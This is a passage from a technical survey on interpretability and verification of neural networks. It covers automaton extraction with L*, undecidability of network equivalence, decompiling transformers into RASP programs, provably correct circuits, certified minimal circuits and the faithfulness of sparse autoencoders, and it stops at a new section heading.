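Weiss and colleagues also trained two networks to recognise strings with balanced parentheses, such as a(b(c)), with letters allowed anywhere. No finite automaton can do this for every string, because it would need a separate state for each depth of nesting, and the depth is unlimited. If the declared domain allows at most eight levels, ten states are enough: one for each depth from 0 to 8, and one for strings that can no longer become balanced.

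Both networks were perfect on their training sets of about 44,600 strings, which had up to 11 levels of nesting. After an early correction, L* proposed an automaton that was right for one level of nesting. The counterexample (()) led to an automaton for two levels, ((())) led to one for three, and so on up to eight. Most of these counterexamples took less than ten seconds to find. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses that balance, so in the same 400 seconds random search reached only two levels for the GRU and three for the LSTM.

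The GRU's next counterexample was a deeply nested string with unbalanced parentheses, which the automaton rejected and the network accepted. The earlier counterexamples had exposed faults in the automaton, but this one showed that the network had not learned the language, despite its perfect training score.

L* treats the two cases alike because it gets all its answers from the network. In both cases the automaton described the network incorrectly, so L* had to change it. Only someone who knows what the network was supposed to learn can recognise the network's mistake. After L* took the unbalanced string into account, its next automaton was larger and only vaguely resembled the earlier ones. It described the network more accurately but the intended language less accurately.

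The growing series of automata also shows a limit of explaining a network by a finite automaton. A short program can handle every depth by adding 1 to a counter at each opening parenthesis, subtracting 1 at each closing one, and accepting if the counter never falls below 0 and ends at 0. If a network counted like this without limit, L* would keep adding states and never finish. A reader of the first few automata could guess the counting program, but L* can't produce it because it only builds finite automata.

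### When the simple automaton is almost right

Requiring exact equivalence can make an explanation much less simple, as an example from the 2018 paper shows. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to accept strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them and repeats of a digit allowed until the next one appears. The network made no mistakes on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within ten seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for this language, which needs only seven states.

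After another 85 seconds, the method found that the network accepted aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5, and more mistakes followed. When the 400 seconds ran out, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and at least 99.9% of random ones, but the method still hadn't accepted it as equivalent.

The seven-state automaton also agrees with the network on all 22,000 training and test strings. If the declared domain is only those strings, it is the better explanation, because it is just as accurate and far easier to understand, but it is false if the domain is every string. Someone who wanted to know whether the network was safe to use would probably learn more from the counterexample aca11 than from either automaton.

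Sometimes the method finds faults in a network without producing a useful automaton. Another network had perfect training and test scores on simple email addresses, but the search soon showed that it accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, neither of which contains an @ sign. After about three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

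### Why no general equivalence test exists

A complete teacher would have to decide whether an arbitrary recurrent network is equivalent to an automaton. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved that a closely related problem is undecidable. The problem is to decide whether two recurrent networks used as language models are equivalent, meaning that they give every string the same probability. After each symbol, such a network gives a probability to every possible next symbol and to the string ending there. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities given to each of its symbols and to its ending.

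The proof reduces the halting problem to this question, using a 1995 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. Given a machine M, the proof uses an alphabet containing only the symbol a.

1. Build a network that simulates one more step of M each time it reads a symbol. One value in the network, h, is 1 at the step when M halts and 0 at every other step.
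2. Give the next symbol a the score 0 and the end of the string the score h. The network converts these scores into probabilities, so that the string ends with probability eʰ/(1 + eʰ).
3. If M never halts, h is always 0 and both probabilities are always 1/2. A string of n a's then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
4. If M halts after T steps, the probability of ending there is about 0.73, so a string of T a's has a higher probability than 1/2ᵀ⁺¹.

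The network is therefore equivalent to a trivial one, which always predicts 1/2, if and only if M never halts. As with the programs A and Z, the length of the string limits how many steps of M the network can simulate. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether a network has an equivalent with at most a given number of neurons. In this example, the trivial network needs no hidden neurons, but it is equivalent to the original only if M never halts.

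*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) replaces the trivial network with a weighted automaton, a finite automaton that assigns numbers to strings rather than accepting or rejecting them. This automaton has a single state, from which it either reads another *a* or stops, each with probability 1/2. Equivalence between a network and a weighted automaton is therefore undecidable even for an automaton this simple. By contrast, Chen and colleagues note that a known algorithm compares two deterministic weighted automata in time proportional to the size of the alphabet times the cube of their total number of states.

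The construction also works for networks that only accept or reject. We can make the network reject a string if M halts exactly at its last symbol and accept it otherwise. Then M never halts if and only if the network is equivalent to a one-state automaton that accepts every string. So no improvement to Weiss and colleagues' method could make it a complete teacher for all networks of this idealised kind.

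### What changes with limited precision

The undecidability proofs need numbers of unlimited precision, because the network stores M's tape in the digits of a few fractions. A hundred bits of tape take a hundred base-4 digits, or 200 bits of precision, and M may use any amount of tape. With fixed precision, a network that classifies strings is a finite automaton, like the neural circuits with finitely many symbols, and the parallel search can decide whether two such networks are equivalent.

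That automaton is far too large to search in full. A state vector of 50 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴¹. The bound on the shortest counterexample is of the same order, so it is too large to be useful. Mascherbauer and Aichernig's guarantee that L* finishes applies to such a network, because its language is regular, but the automaton L* builds might need an astronomical number of states. Weiss and colleagues stopped some extractions early because they found that automata could grow beyond 30,000 states.

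Limiting the length of the strings doesn't make the problem easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that, with unlimited precision, deciding whether a network and a weighted automaton agree on all strings up to a given length is EXP-hard. The time needed can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the problem, including the number of digits in the length limit.

Approximate equivalence is decidable if each model's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. To check whether the two models' probabilities for any string differ by more than c, we can list strings and compare their probabilities until the listed strings account for at least 1 − c of the total in each model. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. However, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary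 network's probabilities add up to 1.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that this approximate comparison is NP-hard for strings of limited length, even when each number in the network fits in two bits. Their proof uses a network so simple that the probability it assigns to a string depends only on the string's length. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which branches at random into many paths that together encode a hard logic problem. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about how hard it is to check a small deterministic automaton like the ones L* produces.

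## Small trained networks rewritten as short programs

L* builds only finite automata, but researchers in two 2026 studies rewrote trained networks in richer languages. One group judged its programs by how often they agreed with the network, while the other accepted a result only if it came with a proof.

### A programming language for transformers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, letters or numbers. It keeps a vector for each position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

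Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced a programming language called RASP in 2021, with instructions that imitate these components. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into a dialect they call D-RASP. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token and the position number at each place in the input. It then uses four kinds of step:

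- Select gives a score to every pair consisting of a position and either itself or an earlier position.
- Aggregate turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of a variable over the positions.
- An element-wise step applies a function to the variables at each position separately.
- Project turns a variable into scores for the next token. The program adds up all such scores and predicts the token with the highest total.

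Select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head, and element-wise steps do the work of the small networks.

For example, one extracted program copies a list with no repeats, such as 7 3 9. It labels each position with the token just before it, so the 3 gets the label 7 and the 9 gets the label 3. After writing 7, the program selects the position labelled 7 and outputs the token there, which is 3. Special rules for the markers around the list control how it starts and when it stops. The method works only if no token repeats. In 7 3 7 9, both the 3 and the 9 have the label 7, so the label doesn't determine which comes next.

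### An exact translation that nobody could read

A transformer adds the output of every component to a running total at each position. Each vector is a sum of pieces computed along different routes through the network, and the translation gives each piece its own variable. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying their vectors using a table of weights. Since a product of two sums is a sum of products, one head becomes a set of select steps, one for each pair of pieces. In the first layer there are only two pieces, from `token` and `pos`, so each head needs four select steps.

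This algebra doesn't work for layer normalisation, which divides each vector by a measure of how spread out its entries are. The divisor changes with the input, so Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace it. They prove that if the constant always gives exactly the same result, the D-RASP program is equivalent to the transformer. Real networks satisfy this assumption at best approximately, and some are far from satisfying it.

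The exact program is enormous because the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds an averaged copy of every existing variable, so the four heads together multiply the number of variables by five. A separate element-wise step for each of these variables then doubles the total. The program starts with 2 variables and has 20 after one layer, 200 after two and 2,000 after three. In the fourth layer, each head needs a select step for every pair of those 2,000 variables, which makes 4 × 2,000 × 2,000, or 16 million, select steps. The full program for one four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network with the same number of heads.

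Even a perfectly equivalent program of that length would explain nothing, since it is no easier to understand than the network's weights.

### Cutting sixteen million lines to three

Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable switch to each connection in the network. Turning a connection off replaces what it carried with a fixed vector. They train the switches to keep as few connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original ones. They start with connections between whole components, then split the remaining ones into separate routes and pairs, so they only ever write out a small part of the full program. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry".

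The four-layer network above had learned to name the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning left a program with three lines, which do the following:

1. Average `token` over all positions so far, with equal weights. This gives each token's share of the input.
2. Use each letter's share as its score, and ignore the markers at the start and end of the string.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, so that the letter with the largest share is the prediction.

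The string b a b c has six positions, counting the two markers. The letter b has a share of 2/6, while a and c have 1/6 each, so the program outputs b.

Huang and colleagues also trained the one-layer network from ten random starting points. The ten pruned networks had seven different patterns of connections, but all gave the same program. Makou and colleagues found the same thing in their copying circuits.

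On sampled strings, the program agreed with the one-layer network 99% of the time and with the four-layer network 100% of the time, rounded to the nearest percent. The program and a network could still differ on ties, for example. The program gives tied letters equal scores, but a network with slightly uneven weights would score one of them higher.

### Which networks became programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a translation as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs of up to 150 tokens. Agreement on an input required the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so a single differing number in a sorted list is a disagreement.

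The researchers trained networks on eleven algorithmic tasks. On eight of them, including sorting, counting and copying without repeats, at least one network still worked on longer inputs, and the researchers could translate the networks that did into short programs. They couldn't translate the networks that failed on longer inputs, including those for binary addition and for deciding whether the number of 1s is even. They also trained networks on 17 formal languages. Networks for 14 of these worked on longer inputs, and the researchers translated nine of the 14 into short programs. The networks for the other three languages failed on longer inputs, and the researchers couldn't translate them.

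These results support an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. But the pattern is less consistent across repeated training runs. On one task, Huang and colleagues translated two of ten networks, although none of the ten generalised well. On another, all ten generalised well, but they translated only seven.

Six networks were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. Shrinking the declared domain to inputs of up to 50 tokens made three of them translatable. The resulting programs couldn't explain why the networks failed on longer inputs, because the programs no longer matched the networks there. For the other three networks, replacing layer normalisation with a constant divisor still destroyed nearly all agreement, even on short inputs.

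### What 90% agreement leaves out

A program that agrees with a network on 95% of sampled inputs is not equivalent to it, and even perfect agreement on a sample wouldn't prove equivalence. The short program is readable but usually only approximately equivalent to the network, whereas the exact translation is unreadable but equivalent under the assumption about layer normalisation.

Replacing some of a program's steps with library functions made it more readable but sometimes less accurate. For a network that finds the majority in three interleaved strings of bits, agreement fell from 92% after pruning to 80% after the replacement. For a network that counts from one number to another, it fell from 94% to 86%. Both published programs are therefore below the 90% threshold. However, average agreement across all the translated networks stayed at 95%.

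A short program may also contain a step that is hard to understand. Only 19% of the element-wise steps in the published programs match a function in the library. The rest are functions taken from the network, and a reader has to work out what they do from example inputs and outputs.

The program for parentheses nested up to four deep is one of these. It has four lines. It averages `token` with equal weights, as in the letter program, and an element-wise step then decides which symbols may come next. The start marker occurs exactly once, so dividing the other shares by its share recovers the number of opening and closing parentheses. From sample inputs, Huang and colleagues read off three rules:

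- an opening parenthesis may follow if fewer than four are still open;
- a closing one may follow if at least one is open;
- the string may end if none is open.

This is much closer to the counting program a person would write than an automaton with a separate state for each depth is. But the rules are the researchers' description of a learned function, and nobody has proved that the function obeys them on every string.

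### Circuits that come with a proof

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, wanted a guarantee for every input. They trained networks to answer questions about families and graphs, such as whether one person is another's uncle, or whether a path of at most six edges leads from x to y. A graph here is a set of points, some red, joined by one-way edges. The training examples had 10 to 40 people or points, but the declared domain includes families and graphs of every finite size. It excludes impossible cases, such as a person who has two fathers or is their own ancestor.

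Each network applies one small circuit to every object, or to every pair of objects. The circuit can use built-in operations that test whether some related object has a property, test whether all of them do, or add up their contributions to a maximum of 8. After each round, the network rounds its internal values to +1 or −1. Once Hara and Watanabe have proved a circuit correct, they freeze it and let later circuits use its output.

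A circuit is accepted if it can be proved equivalent to a logical formula extracted from it, and that formula can be proved equivalent to the target rule, both on the whole declared domain.

The method for extracting the formula calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. At every step it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value always lies within the range. The simplest case is a circuit that decides whether a person x has a father.

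1. In every possible family, each person's four internal values start at +1.
2. The only thing that can still vary is the strongest signal from x's father. It is 0 if x has no father and about 0.482 if x has one.
3. Working through the saved weights, the final score is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 with one.
4. The circuit answers yes if the score is at least 0. It is therefore equivalent to the formula "there is a y such that y is the father of x".

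These two cases cover families of any size. Counting needs more cases, but still a finite number. If each neighbour contributes about 0.482, the total reaches the maximum of 8 at 17 neighbours, so checking 0 to 16 neighbours and "17 or more" is enough. Other researchers similarly use ranges to certify networks whose inputs vary continuously.

### Comparing the formula with the target

The network for paths of at most six edges is an example of how the rest of the proof works. It could use two circuits that Hara and Watanabe had already proved correct, for paths of at most two and at most four edges. The target rule holds when y is within four edges of x, or within two edges of some point z that is within four edges of x. The learned circuit instead splits the path into at most two edges followed by at most four.

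The two formulas describe the same pairs of points, though they look different. Suppose they disagreed on some pair in a large graph. One formula would be true because of a path of at most six edges. If we deleted everything except that path, this formula would stay true and the other would stay false, because deleting edges can't create a path. So any disagreement would also appear in a graph with at most seven points, and there are only finitely many of those to check.

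As with finite automata, restricting the language limits how far the checker must search for a counterexample. The argument for this limit fails if a formula requires some edge or family relation to be absent, because deleting edges could then make a false formula true. The checker can't settle most such formulas.

For each training run, Hara and Watanabe therefore prove that the circuit is correct, find a counterexample, or get an inconclusive result. The table shows selected tasks, with ten runs for each. The last column gives the number of runs with no errors on the validation and test data.

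| Task | Proved | Counterexample | Inconclusive | No errors in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Grandparent | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Uncle | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mother's uncle | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Path of at most four edges | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Path of at most six edges | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| All ten main tasks (100 runs) | 74 | 13 | 13 | 79 |
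| Sister (auxiliary task) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Hara and Watanabe proved 74 of the 100 circuits for the main tasks. They also proved 22 of the 40 circuits for auxiliary tasks, which serve as parts of later circuits.

For the sister relation, six of the ten circuits made no errors on about 2.5 million test predictions each, but only one was proved correct. The results for the other five were inconclusive, so those circuits may be right or wrong.

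Two inconclusive circuits from the counting tasks were wrong despite perfect test scores. One was supposed to recognise points with exactly one outgoing edge, and the other points with exactly two, but their formulas also required that at least one point in the graph not be red. Hara and Watanabe therefore constructed graphs in which every point is red, and both circuits gave wrong answers. Random testing was very unlikely to reveal this because each point had a one-in-four chance of being red, so even the smallest test graphs, with ten points, would be entirely red only about once in a million. A third inconclusive circuit was correct, but its formula contained redundant conditions that the checker had not simplified.

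Test accuracy can also make a group of mostly wrong circuits look good. The ten circuits for paths of at most six edges got 97.6% of test pairs right overall, though eight of the circuits were wrong. In the largest test graphs, with 500 points, every pair had such a path, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100% there.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds its results. A small rounding error could change the result if an internal value is close to the threshold between +1 and −1. In the circuit for fathers, one internal value is less than 0.005 from the threshold.

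### Returning counterexamples to training

A counterexample can also help repair a network. Hara and Watanabe tested this on two simple tasks. Each network started with only six labelled pairs, all from a single three-point graph. The tasks were to predict whether an edge runs from y to x (reversal) and whether an edge joins x and y in either direction (symmetrisation).

A checker examined each network up to three times, after 200, 400 and 600 training updates, and training stopped if the checker accepted it. In half of the runs, any counterexample became an extra training example. Hara and Watanabe compared four checkers:

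- Two of them tested exact equivalence, one with the target formula visible and one with it hidden. Sixteen cases were enough for this, because the answers depended only on whether there was an edge in each direction and whether each point was red.
- The partial checker tested only general properties, such as whether adding edges could ever change a yes to a no.
- The finite checker compared the network with the target on eight fixed graphs.

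There were 160 runs, one for each combination of two tasks, ten starting points, four checkers, and feedback on or off. The two exact checkers gave identical results because the training never used the visible formula, so they share a row in the table. Each number in the table is out of ten runs.

| Task | Checker | Correct and accepted, no feedback | Correct and accepted, feedback | Wrong but accepted, feedback |
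|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Exact | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Reversal | Partial | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Reversal | Finite | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Symmetrisation | Exact | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Symmetrisation | Partial | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Symmetrisation | Finite | 2 | 7 | 0 |

With an exact checker, feeding counterexamples back into training produced three more correct networks on each task. That is a large gain from little information. Each run could train on at most two counterexamples, because any found at the third check came too late to use.

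The finite checker led to more correct networks on symmetrisation than the exact one. Its counterexamples were different and may have been more useful for training, though with ten runs the difference in results could be chance. Only the exact checkers guaranteed that an accepted network was correct. When feedback was on, the partial checker accepted every network, including eight wrong ones for symmetrisation, and it would also have accepted a network that always outputs yes.

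Unlike L*, a neural network doesn't always make progress after a counterexample. Even with exact checking and feedback, two runs for reversal and five for symmetrisation ended without a correct network.

### Knowing the answer in advance

Hara and Watanabe knew the target rule before training. They used it to decide when to stop training and which version of a circuit to keep, checking up to seven versions in each run. They also chose the built-in operations and which earlier circuits each network could use. Their training method favored few connections and clear internal values, which make formulas easier to extract.

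Someone explaining an existing network usually has none of these advantages. They have no target formula to compare it with, and they can't retrain it until it is easy to analyse. Huang and colleagues came closer to these conditions by training ordinary transformers with standard methods, although they knew what each one was supposed to do.

The formula explains the circuit because the two are proved equivalent, and that proof doesn't depend on the target. Comparing the formula with the target shows whether the circuit learned the right rule. In one of the grandparent runs, the result was inconclusive, but extraction succeeded, and the formula simplifies to "x is not a parent of y". The network was therefore treating almost any two people as grandchild and grandparent. The formula explains the network well, even though the network learned the wrong rule.

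This extraction completed on all 26 inconclusive runs from the main and auxiliary tasks, so it may often be possible to find an equivalent formula for circuits of this type when the rule is unknown.

The extracted formula may still need simplifying. Ten circuits learned to recognise points with an edge to a red point, and their extracted formulas ranged from 34 to 355,428 characters. Automatic simplification reduced all ten to the same 34-character formula without using the target. If the rule were unknown, nobody could be sure in advance that such a short formula existed.

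### A proof about the extracted machine

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to carry out algorithms on an unlimited grid. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves. It learns from records of a hand-written program doing the same job. The records include what the program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

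After training on 25 binary additions of numbers with at most three digits, some of the networks correctly added numbers with 5,000 digits. Adding two such numbers that consist entirely of 1s takes 50,070,010 steps, and these networks performed every step correctly.

But the training data did not force the networks to learn addition. Papazov and colleagues built a wrong controller that matches the hand-written program on every pair of numbers with up to three digits, but stops too early on some longer ones. It needs only 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct program. They also prove that for these grid programs, as for programs in general, no algorithm can calculate how far testing would have to go.

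The researchers therefore extracted a finite-state controller from each trained network. One method groups similar internal vectors from sample runs into states, and another keeps only the most probable transition from each state. GPT-6 Astra then used relational invariants to prove that the extracted controllers are equivalent to the known algorithms for inputs of any length, and the researchers checked the proofs. One of these controllers can simulate any Turing machine that uses binary symbols, although its network trained on only five example machines.

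These proofs connect the extracted controller to the target algorithm, but they don't show that the controller is equivalent to the network. To show that, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that the network's internal vectors stay close enough to the extracted states on every run. Their evidence for this assumption comes from sample runs. In one experiment, the extracted controller stopped changing after 23 runs.

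Hara and Watanabe didn't need such an assumption because their circuits run for a fixed number of rounds and reset their internal values to exactly +1 or −1 after each round. The networks on the grid may run for any number of steps without resetting their vectors, so small deviations could build up.

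## Partial explanations of networks certified over a range of inputs

Hara and Watanabe designed and trained their circuits to be easy to analyse. Researchers who study ordinary image classifiers and language models have had to accept weaker guarantees. They explain one part of a network and prove that the explanation stays close to that part's behaviour on a limited range of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph.

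### Four kinds of minimal circuit

If a few of a network's components, called a circuit, can reproduce its behaviour without the rest, they are a candidate explanation. People generally prefer the smallest circuit, but "smallest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates them with a toy network of six parts. Each part computes one bit from the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs the XOR of all six bits.

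| Part | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₂ XOR x₂ |

The XOR of a bit with itself is 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. The network therefore outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its parts is also x₂ on all four inputs.

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal breaks it. The whole network qualifies, because removing v₁ breaks it, even though v₆ does nothing.
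- It is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it. An example is v₁, v₂ and v₃. Removing v₂ and v₃ together, however, leaves v₁, which is faithful alone.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it. An example is v₂ and v₄, since x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂ is x₂ and neither part is enough alone.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer parts. Here that circuit is v₁.

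A common way to find circuits is to try removing one part at a time and keep each removal that leaves the circuit faithful. On this network, the method removes v₆ and then stops at five parts, because removing any one of them changes the output. This can happen because adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, v₁ alone is faithful, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that when adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the same method always finds a subset-minimal one.

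### Comparing a network with its circuit

For real image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues require only that the outputs of the network and the circuit differ by at most a tolerance δ. They check this for every image within a small distance of some given images.

1. Make a copy of the network, and fix every component outside the circuit at 0 in the copy.
2. Feed the same input to the network and the copy.
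3. Ask a neural-network verifier whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.

This is a miter for continuous inputs, with a tolerance added. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the possible outputs. These bounds may be wider than necessary, so the verifier sometimes fails to certify a circuit that is close enough. The search then keeps a component it could have removed, which makes the circuit larger but not wrong.

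Hadad and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical search that tested only sampled images, running both on 100 batches of images from each of four datasets. The table gives average sizes, counted in neurons for the digits and in filters (which scan an image for a pattern) for the other datasets.

| Images | Size, sampling | Within tolerance on whole region, sampling | Size, certified | Time, certified |
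|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All certified circuits stayed within the tolerance and needed only about one to three extra components. Certification took longer than sampling, which took less than half a second per circuit.

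Fixing the other components at 0 is somewhat arbitrary, because they may never all be 0 in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certified circuits that stay within the tolerance when the other components take any values they could have on images in the region. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found by fixing the other components at 0 passed this stricter test. The circuits certified under the stricter test were about the same size as those, and slightly smaller on the digits.

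Adding components to a circuit that meets both guarantees usually can't make it violate them, because the check already covers the values the added components might take. (The proof needs some technical conditions on the regions.) The one-at-a-time search then finds a subset-minimal circuit.

To look for the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. These sets give a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, so no smaller faithful circuit exists.

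These guarantees cover only the neighbourhoods of particular images, and another batch may need a different circuit. A circuit of 19 filters shows which components are enough, but not what they compute. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will find the same circuit even if a limited number of its examples change. A stable circuit could still differ from the network on other inputs.

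### Stand-ins for the layers of a language model

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. Researchers often train a second network to imitate part of the model and interpret that instead. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested two kinds of stand-in:

- A sparse autoencoder takes the vector that the model stores for one token at one layer, converts it into a much longer list of numbers called features, and then reconstructs the vector from them. Training keeps most features at 0. In the one for layer 6 of GPT-2, the vector has 768 numbers and there are 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical input.
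- A transcoder has the same design, but it learns to reproduce the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network that transforms each position's vector separately.

Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A safety auditor could then read the labels to see what the original model is representing, provided the stand-in matches it.

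One of Ladner and Althoff's examples is a request for instructions on how to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, such as one about mould growth. Ladner and Althoff then made small changes to the sentence, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and used the resulting vectors to define a region. They found a vector in this region for which all four biological features dropped out of the top eight. They searched the region rather than a list of sentences, so perhaps no sentence produces this vector.

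The same caution applies to their tests on five families of models. For each sentence, they recorded the vectors produced by a set of paraphrases and took the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges define a box, which they searched for the vector that most changed the list of the 20 strongest features. They measured the overlap between the old and new lists as the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one.

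When the paraphrases changed only one word, the average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across the models and stand-ins, which means that roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features were kept. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features. Real paraphrases may lower the overlap less, since the box includes combinations of values that none of them produces, but a better search could find a vector that lowers it more.

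### Delta-equivalence

A stand-in whose features never changed would have perfect overlap whatever the model did, so stable features alone don't make a stand-in trustworthy. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the outputs match. A stand-in is δ-equivalent to the part it replaces if, for every vector in the region, each number in its output is within δ of the corresponding number in the original's. If δ is 0, this is ordinary equivalence on that region.

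A verifier and a search for bad inputs bound the smallest possible δ. The verifier proves an upper limit on the error, and the search finds an actual error, which gives a lower limit. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper limits were 0.055 and 0.225 with one-word changes, and 0.187 and 1.935 with full rephrasing.

In GPT-2, the certified upper limit on the autoencoder's error at layer 1 was typically below 1, which is about how much the model's own vectors can change when somebody rewords the input. The errors grew in later layers, to the point that Ladner and Althoff doubted the features could support any meaningful interpretation. The lower limits on the error grew too, so the increase was not only due to loose upper limits. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, which only have to reproduce their input.

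Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of errors that a verifier couldn't rule out. This lowered the certified limit by about 90% and cut the number of active features on a typical input from 74 to 14. The limit was still loose, with a median of about 50, although the typical box extended only about 0.7 in each direction from its centre.

Retraining made the limit worse on very small regions. When each number in the vector could change by at most 0.01, the median limit rose from 11 to 30. The retrained autoencoder apparently reproduces the original vector less accurately, but its error grows more slowly as the vector changes.

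Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. They attribute this largely to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. This is reasonable, because a faithful stand-in should change when the model does. But the 21% figure measures changes in final predictions on real paraphrases, while the guarantee is about features and covers the whole box, so it's hard to tell how much of the instability comes from GPT-2.

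Ladner and Althoff also checked each layer separately, using the vectors that paraphrases produce at that layer. To verify the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box they checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes were about five times too small for this. The certified limits therefore don't yet bound how far the model's final output could change if stand-ins replaced all its layers.

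### Proving a minimum accuracy

Earlier work did produce guarantees about the final outputs of whole networks, though the networks were very small. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. They proved a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs. "Output the largest number" is itself a program, so a proof that a network is at least 95% accurate is also a proof that it differs from this program on at most 5% of inputs. Random testing could support the same claim only with some level of confidence.

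The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network, and it quickly becomes impractical for longer lists. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs based on how the networks work. Each network has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The head copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one usually dominates the output.

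One of the shorter proofs checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For the list 5, 40, 12, 9, it checks lists made up of the largest number (40), the last number (9), and either 5 or 12. The head outputs a weighted average, so if the network is right on all these simpler lists, it is also right on the original list. The proof treats the last number separately because the network makes its prediction at that position.

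| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the worst case | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation further greatly weakens the guarantee, because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues replaced each of several tables of weights with a simple approximation. Each approximation was close, but the worst-case combined error was far larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why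 small errors in a network don't build up.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation. This makes it possible to measure whether an explanation meets the requirement of being easier to understand than its target, although a short calculation can still be hard to follow.

### Testing rival explanations with proofs

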